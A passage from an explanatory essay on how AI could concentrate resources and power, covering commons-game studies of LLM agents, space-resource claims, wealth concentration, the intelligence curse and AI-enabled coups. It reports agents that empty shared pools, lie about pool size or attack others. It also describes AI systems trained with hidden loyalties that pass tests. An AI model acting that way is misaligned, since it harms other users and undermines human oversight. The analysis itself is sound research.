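Group size matters because a selfish agent does less damage in a large group. An agent that takes double removes an extra 12.5 percent of the stock in a group of 4, but less than 1 percent in a group of 64. A small group without selfish agents also does so well that other users copy it. The simulation leaves out contracts, reputations and the cost of switching models, all of which might slow the spread of selfish instructions. But it shows how a shortage could get worse even when every agent does what its owner asked.

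Simpler software has already caused a problem of this kind. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that competed to download AI training data from small code-hosting websites and sent so much traffic that some sites went down. The crawlers' owners got data while other people lost access to those sites. This is evidence about what happens when owners compete, but it isn't evidence about software with its own goals.

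### When one agent can take everything

All agents in those games have the same power, but an actor with far more compute than its rivals might not face the same limits. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gives four copies of a model a shared pool that starts at $120 and doubles after each round, but can't exceed $120. In one version, all four are equal. In the others, one agent chooses after seeing what the rest have taken. This agent is either a "boss", who can take up to $30 like everyone else, or a "king", who can take everything left. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it.

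Borah tested 11 models, with five runs of each game. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

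The kings that emptied the pool early usually hurt themselves too. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the others take $15 each, a king that takes the remaining $75 earns $25, but only once. If it takes nothing, it earns $18.75 and the pool refills, so it can earn the same amount every round, for a total of $225. The result shows that these models often misuse unchecked power, but not that they are good at turning it into a lasting advantage.

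### When there isn't enough for everyone

Restraint can save a lake that can feed everyone, but in some shortages there is not enough for everyone, however carefully people share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds this case to the fishery. Five agents each need 7 units of fish a round. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, just enough for four. The agents can talk, and in some runs they can also write laws as computer code and vote on them. These laws can limit catches, share out savings or exile a member.

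Rehm tested eight models, with five runs of each, and counted how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. When fish were plentiful, 52.5 percent of groups succeeded without laws and 75 percent with them, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version of the lake, no group succeeded without laws and one in 40 succeeded with them. Agents often proposed to exile a named member, but only 1.6 percent of these proposals passed across all versions.

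A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate in the harshest version to 27.5 percent, even though the agents still had to pass a law to use it. The reserve could cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, and agents almost stopped proposing exile. More reasoning also led to a 27.5 percent success rate, but every successful group succeeded by removing members. Similar agents can therefore share resources or exclude members depending on what else is available to them, so spare supplies are worth measuring as well as the agents' behaviour.

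### How these tests mislead

Small changes in wording can have larger effects than the shortage itself. In Rehm's study, a single sentence could raise the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt gave agents no goal but told them that they could kill others to get their energy. A model trained on human stories may treat this as a cue to act out a survival drama, so the 83 percent attack rate may depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

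Agents in these games also face much weaker deterrents to taking too much than they would in reality. They usually don't have to pay for what they take, stay within a budget or face police. In a real chip shortage, the price would rise and some buyers would drop out, but simulated fish don't become more expensive as they run out. The resource may also behave differently, since overfishing can wipe out a lake's fish, while chips keep working whoever buys them. The fishery results are therefore more relevant to shared computing services and emergency reserves than to ownership of land or chips.

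Results also change with the model and the rules. GPT-4o succeeded in 53 percent of its GovSim runs but in all of Borah's games between equals, where agents also earn money from what they leave in the pool. Both used the same model, so the difference can't be due to progress in AI. Newer models aren't always more restrained. GPT-5 emptied the pool in every run as king, while the older GPT-4o preserved it. Many of the 2026 results come from small, cheap models, and a company with a lot at stake would probably use a stronger one.

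To find out whether agents seek resources for themselves, researchers could give an agent a long, realistic task and leave spare money or computing power within reach without mentioning it in the prompt. They would compare what the agent took with what the task needed, then repeat the test with different wording and with an explicit ban on taking the spare resources. Testing how agents act for competing owners would require agents from different companies, along with prices, budgets and contracts. That test should also count what other users lost, because an agent can serve its owner by leaving others with less.

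## Assessing claims to resources no one owns

Nobody owns the deep seabed beyond national waters, the orbits around Earth, the Moon, the asteroids or the sunlight that misses our planet. Whoever gets to one of these resources first could start using it without having to buy it or fight for it, as a government would have to do to get someone else's mine.

### Keeping a lead or enlarging it

In a Forethought essay, Davidson treats claiming unowned resources as a separate way to outgrow the world, alongside faster growth on Earth. If countries claim new resources in proportion to the size of their economies, the leader's share stays the same. Its share rises only if being ahead lets it claim more than its proportion, as in a winner-takes-all race.

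In an invented example, a country produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and new resources that can produce another 1,000 units come within reach. If countries claim these resources in proportion to their current output, this country adds 600 units and produces 660 out of 1,100, which is still 60 percent. If it claims all the new resources, it produces 1,060 out of 1,100, or 96 percent.

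Even proportional claims can make a temporary lead permanent. In Davidson's example, better technology has given one country 90 percent of world output. Once it reaches the limits of technology, the other countries catch up. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources before they do, it keeps those resources after its technological lead is gone.

Davidson finds a winner-takes-all race plausible but leaves open whether one would happen. Other countries would have good reason to stop a leader from taking everything, since they would be at its mercy afterwards. The leader could promise to respect their sovereignty, but the commitment problem would make that promise hard to trust.

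### How much sunlight misses Earth

Sunlight spreads out evenly over a sphere around the Sun. Earth blocks a disc of that sphere, so the share it intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

R is Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. The result is about 0.45 billionths, or one part in 2.2 billion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two billionths, which is about four times too high and may be a mistake for one part in two billion.

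An economy that used all the sunlight reaching Earth could double its energy use 31 more times before it was using the Sun's entire output. But the sunlight reaching Earth is already roughly 9,000 times humanity's present energy use. For now, the reason to collect solar energy in space is that sites, permits and grid connections on Earth are slow to obtain.

### What a five-year head start does

If equipment in space can build more of itself and doubles every year, a country that starts five years before its rival will have 2⁵ = 32 times its initial amount when the rival starts. If the rival starts with that same initial amount, the first country has 32 of every 33 units, or 97 percent of the total. Its share depends on how many doublings fit into the head start.

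| Equipment doubles every | Leader's advantage after five years | Leader's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 times | 67 |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 85 |
| 1 year | 32 times | 97 |
| 6 months | 1,024 times | 99.9 |

If both then grow at the same rate, these shares stay the same until the resource runs out or someone resists. A rival can also cancel the lead by sending more factories at the start. In the yearly case it would have to send 32 instead of one, which it might be able to afford if launches had become cheap in the meantime.

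The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Materials: there has to be enough to build with. Surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance with collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre would take about 85 percent of the mass of Mercury.
- Transport: new equipment has to reach new sites quickly. If a factory copies itself in one year but the copy travels for two years to the next asteroid, each doubling takes three years, and the five-year lead is worth only a factor of 3.2.
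- Self-replication: the equipment has to make all of its own parts. If 1 percent of each factory's mass has to come from Earth, then doubling a million factories takes as many parts from Earth as 10,000 whole factories contain, and launches limit growth.

Rivals would also have time to respond. One square kilometre of solar collectors would have to double in area 27 times to gather as much sunlight as Earth does, and 58 times to surround the Sun. If the area doubled every year, this would take 27 and 58 years respectively. If it doubled every two weeks, which Davidson thinks advanced technology might achieve, it would take about one year and a little over two.

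### When the race uses up the prize

People who race for a prize can waste much of its value. In Hirshleifer's ratio formula with a decisiveness of 1, if two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each does best by spending 25, so together they use up half its value. Five rivals would spend 16 each, for a total of 80, and ten would spend 9 each, for a total of 90. An auction could cost the bidders just as much, but the seller would receive the money, whereas racers spend it on rockets built mainly to arrive first.

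Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, took this idea much further with a model of settlers spreading between the stars. Their ships, which he calls seeds, land at "oases" such as star systems, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found on open ground is

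G = N / A,

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number that must set out for one to survive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony builds for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in ten survives, so G, the number of surviving seeds per colony, is 100. Some of its descendants could launch fewer seeds after only 50 years, or send them faster and lose more on the way, and they would still multiply and reach the next oases first. As long as G is above 1, some colonies can spread faster by accepting fewer surviving seeds, so the front stabilizes only when G equals 1. By then, each colony at the front uses what it has grown to launch seeds, and on average only one survives. Settlers who would rather stay and build something lasting fall behind the front.

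Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The racers use up whatever supports fast growth and skip projects that take too long to bring returns. He suggests that collecting most of a star's light may be one such project. Many of the resources at stake in Davidson's argument might therefore remain after the racers have moved on.

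The result of Hanson's model depends on there being many generations of independent colonies with differing values. *Space races* contrasts this with settlement over long distances, which takes few generations and limited resources, so competition has less time to select for speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that sending a one-kilogram probe towards each of 10 billion reachable galaxies, at 99 percent of the speed of light, would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. A first mover without close rivals could therefore claim a great deal while using very little energy. Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

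Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) examines how large an advantage a civilisation that cares only about expanding would have over one that also wants its people to live well. The speed of light limits that advantage. Travelling at 99 percent of light speed instead of 90 percent takes nearly five times as much energy per kilogram but makes a ship only 10 percent faster. By Hanson's figures, a wave of settlers moving at 79 percent of the fastest wave's speed still covers half as much volume. The slower group would lose most where both groups were heading for the same stars.

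### What space law forbids and allows

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. So a country can't annex a crater by building a base in it. Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government can't avoid the ban simply by sending a company.

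The treaty does not mention mined ore. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space, but states that this gives the United States no sovereignty over anything. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The usual comparison is with fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own the fish it catches without owning the sea. The Artemis Accords, American-led principles signed by more than 60 countries, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. China and Russia have not signed the accords.

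The comparison fails when the claimant never leaves. The Accords provide for temporary "safety zones" around a site, where others are expected to coordinate before doing anything that could interfere. A zone around a mine that operates for 50 years could work much like a property line, especially at the few places on the Moon that have both ice and nearly constant sunlight. A claimant that collects solar energy doesn't even need a right to extract anything, because it owns its collectors and nobody else can use the light that falls on them.

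### The queue for orbits and frequencies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the radio frequencies that satellites use. A government files its plans, and later applicants have to show that they won't interfere with earlier ones. The ITU sets deadlines for deploying satellites to discourage filings for ones that nobody means to build. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) gives the deadlines as 10 percent of the satellites within nine years, half within 12 and all within 14.

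Filing for a satellite constellation is easier than launching one. Maruccia's *China seeks approval to launch massive orbital satellite constellation* describes two Chinese filings for 96,714 satellites each. At most 1,900 Chinese satellites were in orbit when Forrester wrote. China can wait seven years before launching the first satellite under each filing, but it would then have to launch about 530 a week to complete both constellations on time.

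A filing is therefore a poor measure of control, because it has value only if others believe that the filer can act on it. Green Matters' *China Wants to Launch 200,000 Satellites* reports that Rwanda filed for 327,000 satellites in 2021, more than China has filed for. Other operators carried on much as before because they did not expect Rwanda to build the satellites.

Claims to radio frequencies now extend to the Moon. In November 2026 the ITU adopted its first resolution on lunar frequencies, which China, Russia and Brazil had proposed. Ten countries had already filed plans for lunar missions, according to *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026). The resolution gives no country an exclusive band and leaves the rules for sharing to further technical work.

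### One million data-centre satellites

The first large attempt to put AI infrastructure in orbit, which no one owns, is Starmind, a plan by Elon Musk's company SpaceX for up to a million solar-powered satellites that would serve as data centres. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) conditionally approved it on 25 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) lists the deadlines: one working satellite by 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. SpaceX must also get a final plan for avoiding debris approved before it can use altitudes above 600 kilometres.

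The approval gives SpaceX less than a property right. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that it covers radio links for backup, tracking and control, because the satellites would communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX asked to use those frequencies without protection from interference, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), so it has gained no priority over the radio spectrum. It could still gain physical space in low orbits, which no international body allots. The ITU's rules cover radio but not lasers, so the more satellites use lasers, the less the ITU's queue affects who fills the orbits with near-constant sunlight.

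Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, objected that other operators would have to "plan around a constellation that may never exist", according to Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*. It estimated that the launches would take more than 220 years. If SpaceX did only the minimum before each deadline, it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day in the last two years. Every 25 days, that would add as many satellites as are now in orbit. The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the plan "a fantasy" in WBJB's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), partly because a vacuum makes it hard to cool the computers. SpaceX is counting on its reusable Starship rocket to lift millions of tons a year, and CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* reports that the company hopes to begin as early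 as 2028.

Regulators may not enforce such deadlines strictly. Amazon was supposed to have half of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by July 2026 but had only 331 in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (2026), the FCC waived the deadline, but satellites that Amazon launches late temporarily lose their priority over other systems. SpaceX had wanted them to lose it permanently.

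SpaceX's fleet also offers some evidence on the question Davidson leaves open. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, yet this one American company operates about 11,000 of the roughly 17,000 satellites in orbit, or 65 percent. Shares in space appear to depend more on launch capacity than on the size of an economy, so a leader could get a larger share of space than its share of world output. But these satellites last only about five years, so SpaceX has to keep launching more to maintain its share. A mine or a factory on the Moon might last much longer.

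### The dispute over the seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim it, and companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to explore or mine it. The United States has never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and within days a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to mine metal-rich nodules in the Pacific. The Authority and China objected. By then the Authority had worked on mining rules for more than ten years without agreeing on them.

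A US permit can't make other countries recognise the claim. The company's partner for the mining ship, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, which has joined the convention, and the company's own exploration contracts with the Authority depend on sponsorship from Nauru and Tonga. These governments could make the project harder without using naval force. The need to refine the nodules also makes the claim less valuable, because China could still dominate refining even if American companies mined the ore.

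### What a leader could ignore

No police force enforces these rules, and a country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice. Claimants mostly obey because they need other people's cooperation. Satellite operators, for example, avoid interference because it would harm their own signals too, and they need permission to sell their services abroad. An AI leader might need that cooperation much less, because automation at home could make up for the trade it lost by breaking the rules.

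*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if exclusive grabs plainly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. At present the violation would not be plain, because governments have not agreed how large a safety zone can be, or how many satellites one company can put into the best orbits, before use becomes appropriation. Governments could settle these limits more easily now, while none of them knows who will be ahead.

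They would also need enough time. If equipment doubled every year, they would have decades before a leader's collectors gathered as much sunlight as Earth does. If it doubled every two weeks, they would have about a year. By comparison, the ITU gives an operator seven years to launch a single satellite. Their best opportunity to intervene would come while the leader's equipment still needed parts and launches from Earth. After that, anyone trying to follow would still have to escape Earth's gravity, while the leader would already be in space above them.

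## Tracing how a large share becomes political power

The last question is whether a large share of resources gives its holder lasting power. Private fortunes are the simplest case to start with, because they can become very large without anyone seizing anything.

### How a gap in returns concentrates wealth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one owner has 1 percent of all assets and earns 15 percent a year, while everyone else earns 5 percent. The owner starts with 1/99 as much as everyone else, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.15/1.05 each year, or about 9.5 percent. The owner has half of all assets when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

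ln(99) / ln(1.15/1.05) ≈ 50 years.

If the owner earns 30 percent instead, it takes about 21 years.

These results assume that everyone reinvests all their income, nobody pays tax and the gap in returns never closes. The table shows the 15 percent case with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The owner spends a third of the income | Half of all assets after 99 years |
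| The owner pays a yearly tax of 2 percent of wealth | Half of all assets after 65 years |
| Everyone else spends three-fifths of their income | Half of all assets after 38 years |
| The gap closes after 10 years | The share stops rising at 2.4 percent |
| The owner pays a two-thirds tax on income | The share stays at 1 percent |

Ten points is an unusually large gap. The economist Thomas Piketty found that Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10.2 percent a year on their endowments between 1980 and 2010, while the smallest American university endowments earned 6.2 percent. At those rates, an owner would take 124 years to go from 1 percent of the world's assets to half. A large gap is also hard to keep as an owner grows, because someone with half the world's assets can't invest only in the few best opportunities, as a small fund can.

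### Why automation could remove the brake

Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate by itself, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel write that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

In the past, machines needed people to work with them. When owners added machines faster than the workforce grew, each machine earned less and wages rose. If doubling the number of machines cuts what each one earns by 60 percent, their owners together earn 20 percent less. If it cuts each machine's earnings by only 20 percent, the owners earn 60 percent more. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which suggests that the American economy has been closer to the first case. They expect the second case once machines no longer need workers, with the owners' share of all income approaching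 100 percent.

They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute little to an automated economy. The coefficient for shares in public companies is probably well over 0.9. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

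The gap in returns could also widen. Private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep growing, because much of a new company's value lies in secret technology that only large investors can afford to assess. Today a founder with little money can overtake old fortunes, but that would end if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that somebody already owned. Fortunes also break up when heirs waste their inheritance, but long-lasting trusts could prevent that.

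This is a prediction about shares. Trammell and Patel say wages could be very high in such a world, so concentration could grow without an increase in poverty.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that owners' share of income may rise but doubts that it will get close to 100 percent. Investors stop adding machines when the return, after wear and obsolescence, falls below the 3 to 5 percent a year they want in exchange for waiting to spend their money. Fast progress lowers that return by making machines obsolete sooner. Suppose a $100 machine earns $20 a year. If it loses $10 of its value over the year, the investor makes 10 percent and buys more machines. If better models make it lose $17, the investor makes 3 percent and may stop. If investors stop adding machines, owners might end up with 60 or 80 percent of income, and workers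 with the rest.

This is a good reply to the claim about workers but a weak one to the claim about concentration among owners. Even if workers keep 30 percent of income, the other 70 percent could go to fewer and fewer people if large investors earn higher returns than small ones.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, objected in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AI systems to end up with nearly all capital, because they will be better than people at identifying which new assets are valuable. The descendants of today's rich would then lose out along with everyone else. For this to happen, either the law would have to let AI systems own property or people would have to lose control of what they legally own, and neither is the case today.

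### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Wealth can become political power through the government's budget. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money often neglect their people, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. The argument for AI has four steps:

1. AI does most of the work, so companies stop hiring people.
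2. The government gets its money from AI companies instead of from people's wages.
3. Schools, roads and welfare no longer pay for themselves through higher tax revenue, so the government spends less on them.
4. People without income or useful skills have nothing to withhold, so they can't force the government to change course.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out eventually, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

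The chain could stop at the first step if many kinds of work still need people. It could stop at the third if voters can remove a government that neglects them. Norway, for example, already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per resident. A government that fears a revolt may also share the money, although Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and drones would make revolts much less of a threat.

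They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's and 30 percent of Norway's. But as Norway's case illustrates, a rising share would show that the second step had happened and give little evidence about the third.

### What oil states show

Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, that treated their people very differently despite similar resource income. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat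 of revolt, which was serious in Oman.

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using a standard democracy score. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, they can pay for more police and soldiers, and oil wealth doesn't bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

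Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can make a difference that predates oil look like an effect of it. A country that was a monarchy before it found oil and is still one now adds to the correlation between oil and authoritarian rule, even if the oil changed nothing. They collected data going back as far as 1800 and tested whether each country became less democratic as it came to depend more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

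Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit in many countries, while governments that had nationalised their oil industries collected far more of it afterwards.

If Andersen and Ross are right, what matters most for AI is who collects the income. A government can't live on the profits of an AI company that pays its taxes elsewhere. Their finding is also about dictatorships that stayed in place, so it is weak evidence that a rich democracy would become a dictatorship. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. However, no oil state has been able to manage with almost no human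 workers or soldiers, so these data contain no precedent for the worst case for AI.

### Institutions that drift away from people

The intelligence curse works through rulers who notice that they no longer need people. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no ruler wanted that. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't run without human work, judgement and consent. As AI replaces these, the pressure to serve people weakens:

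1. AI does a task better or more cheaply, so organisations hand it over. Those that refuse fall behind.
2. People lose the power to stop an organisation by quitting, striking or refusing an order.
3. Organisations pay less attention to people and more to their own growth, and they use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
4. The new laws and opinions make it easier to hand over more tasks.

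Suppose people do 90 percent of the work in a tax office and half of them go on strike. The office loses 45 percent of its capacity, and the government has to negotiate. If AI does 95 percent of the work, the same strike reduces the office's capacity by 2.5 percent.

People could break the chain after the second step if they kept a power that doesn't depend on their work, such as the vote. Measures such as strict limits on political spending by companies could also break it at the third. Neither would help much if voters got most of their information from systems that serve those companies.

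Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of economic power. They expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because a government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. People might also keep some power through their ability to cause destruction. They compare this to how people who stopped doing physical work could stay fit by going to the gym. In his comment, the *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that the capacity for violence is a poor foundation for democracy. A biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a government that runs on machines, and a government that feared such weapons would have a reason to control its population more tightly.

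Pensioners are a partial counterexample to both this argument and the intelligence curse. They do little paid work, but rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them because they vote. The counterexample is only partial because the younger people who pay the taxes expect to grow old, so they have a reason to support this spending. If all voters lived on public money, they would have no such allies in the workforce. The drift that Kulveit and his co-authors describe is therefore plausible, but the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

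### Taking power with fewer helpers

Drift might take decades, but a coup can take hours. In December 2024 the South Korean president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them were reluctant to use force, the legislators got in and voted against him, and he gave way before morning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), ask what would happen if a leader didn't need such soldiers. Their argument can be put in four steps:

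1. A few people control AI that can do the work of soldiers, police and officials.
2. They make it loyal to themselves, either openly or by hiding the loyalty during training, or they keep the strongest systems to themselves.
3. The government or the group uses these systems so widely that human refusal no longer stops anything.
4. The group takes power, or an elected leader refuses to give it up.

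A coup is harder to carry out when more people have to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 military units and that each has a 90 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 12 percent. If copies of one AI system control all 20 units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all 20 obey is close to 90 percent. Using one system can also protect democracy, because every unit will refuse illegal orders if the developers train the system well enough to do so.

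*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three kinds of AI-enabled coup. Soldiers or officials could turn an existing army's AI against the government, a private group could build its own armed machines, or an elected leader could use AI to remove the checks on his power. Only the private group would need a large share of chips, factories and metals. An elected leader could start with the authority he already has, so evidence about who owns scarce resources is a poor warning sign for that kind of coup.

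The chain is easiest to break before the third step, while people still do much of the work. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties in AI systems, several institutions could share control of military AI, and armies could buy from more than one supplier. But a hidden loyalty might appear only when someone gives the right signal, so passing a test doesn't prove the system is safe.

### What 272 experts expect

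The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its panel about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can change their own. One risk was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Its definition covered "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to greater inequality.

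Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They did this first assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that they add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy.

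| Measure for power centralisation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity without new safeguards | 3.47 out of 5, fourth highest of the 24 risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm without new safeguards | 18 percent (95 percent interval 12 to 25) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with pragmatic safeguards | 11 percent |
| Experts who put it in their top three concerns | 23.5 percent, second highest |

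The last row comes from a separate question, which asked everyone to choose the three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher.

The 18 percent is not the chance of a dictatorship. The item combines power with unfair distribution, which could get worse without anyone losing political rights, so an expert could have been thinking of economic losses instead. On the other hand, an authoritarian takeover of a single country counted only as severe, the level below catastrophic.

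People rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and just 80 of the 272 claimed to know about this one. People who study a danger may worry about it more than other people do. In forecasting tournaments, subject experts have often given extreme outcomes higher chances than the forecasters with the best records did.

Comparing the two scenarios is more informative, since the same people judged both. They estimated that safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe by about two-fifths for power centralisation, but by nearly three-fifths for competitive races. One panellist explained that the organisations developing AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can hardly reverse this.

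### Competition law

Competition law is best suited to a situation where a few companies collect most of AI's income. The best evidence that it can spread a technology is a 1956 settlement that forced the American telephone monopoly Bell to license all its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found a long-lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but no effect in telecommunications, where Bell kept its market power. Sharing AI technology might likewise help other industries without weakening the leading AI companies, especially if those companies kept most of the chips.

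The most likely failure is that governments act too late. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some data but refused to make it sell its browser. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so a five-year case could end long after the leading AI company had used its position to gain other advantages. RAND's simulations also supported early action where AI progress reinforced itself.

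### Taxes on scarcity rents

A tax on the rent of land or minerals doesn't reduce their supply, and nobody can move them abroad to avoid it. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, and companies still drill there. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources at only about 5 percent of world income, so even a tax that took all of it would leave the other 95 percent, which could still concentrate in a few hands. The resource share could grow if land or minerals became the main limit on an automated economy, though Trammell and Patel think that may be a long way off.

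They therefore favour a progressive tax on capital in general, with especially high rates on large inheritances. But capital is much easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new investment in the other. With returns of 5 percent a year, the investor has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. With returns of 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Countries can cooperate to prevent this. Switzerland gave up much of its bank secrecy after a 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States. But a tax haven that had attracted most of the world's robots would be harder to threaten.

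Albrecht adds that capital taxes would hurt workers as long as machines still need them, because investors would build fewer machines and wages would be lower.

Taxes on AI can also make the intelligence curse worse. A government that takes half of the AI companies' profits reduces private concentration, but it also gains a source of money that doesn't depend on its citizens.

### Wide ownership

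One answer is to give the income or the assets directly to citizens, so that the government has to tax citizens to get it back. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, which shows that such payments can last for decades. But the state can still cut them. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

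Citizens who own shares outright have more protection from the government, but they can also sell those shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry soon belonged to a small group. For this reason, Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people can spend their assets might one day be necessary. They also propose helping small investors pool their money to earn the same returns as large ones. That would reduce the gap in returns that drives concentration, but it would do little for the roughly 25 percent of Americans who have no wealth to invest.

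### Public or shared compute

Public compute can give universities and small companies access to systems they couldn't afford, but so far there is little of it. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Its computing power is roughly 0.3 percent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of that year. A machine of this size can support independent research, including audits of the leading models, but it can't produce models that rival them.

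A much larger public system would create another danger, because a government that controlled most of a country's compute would have the means to stage a coup. Sharing control among parliament, courts, universities and the executive would reduce this danger, unless one party appointed the leaders of all four.

### Bargaining over information

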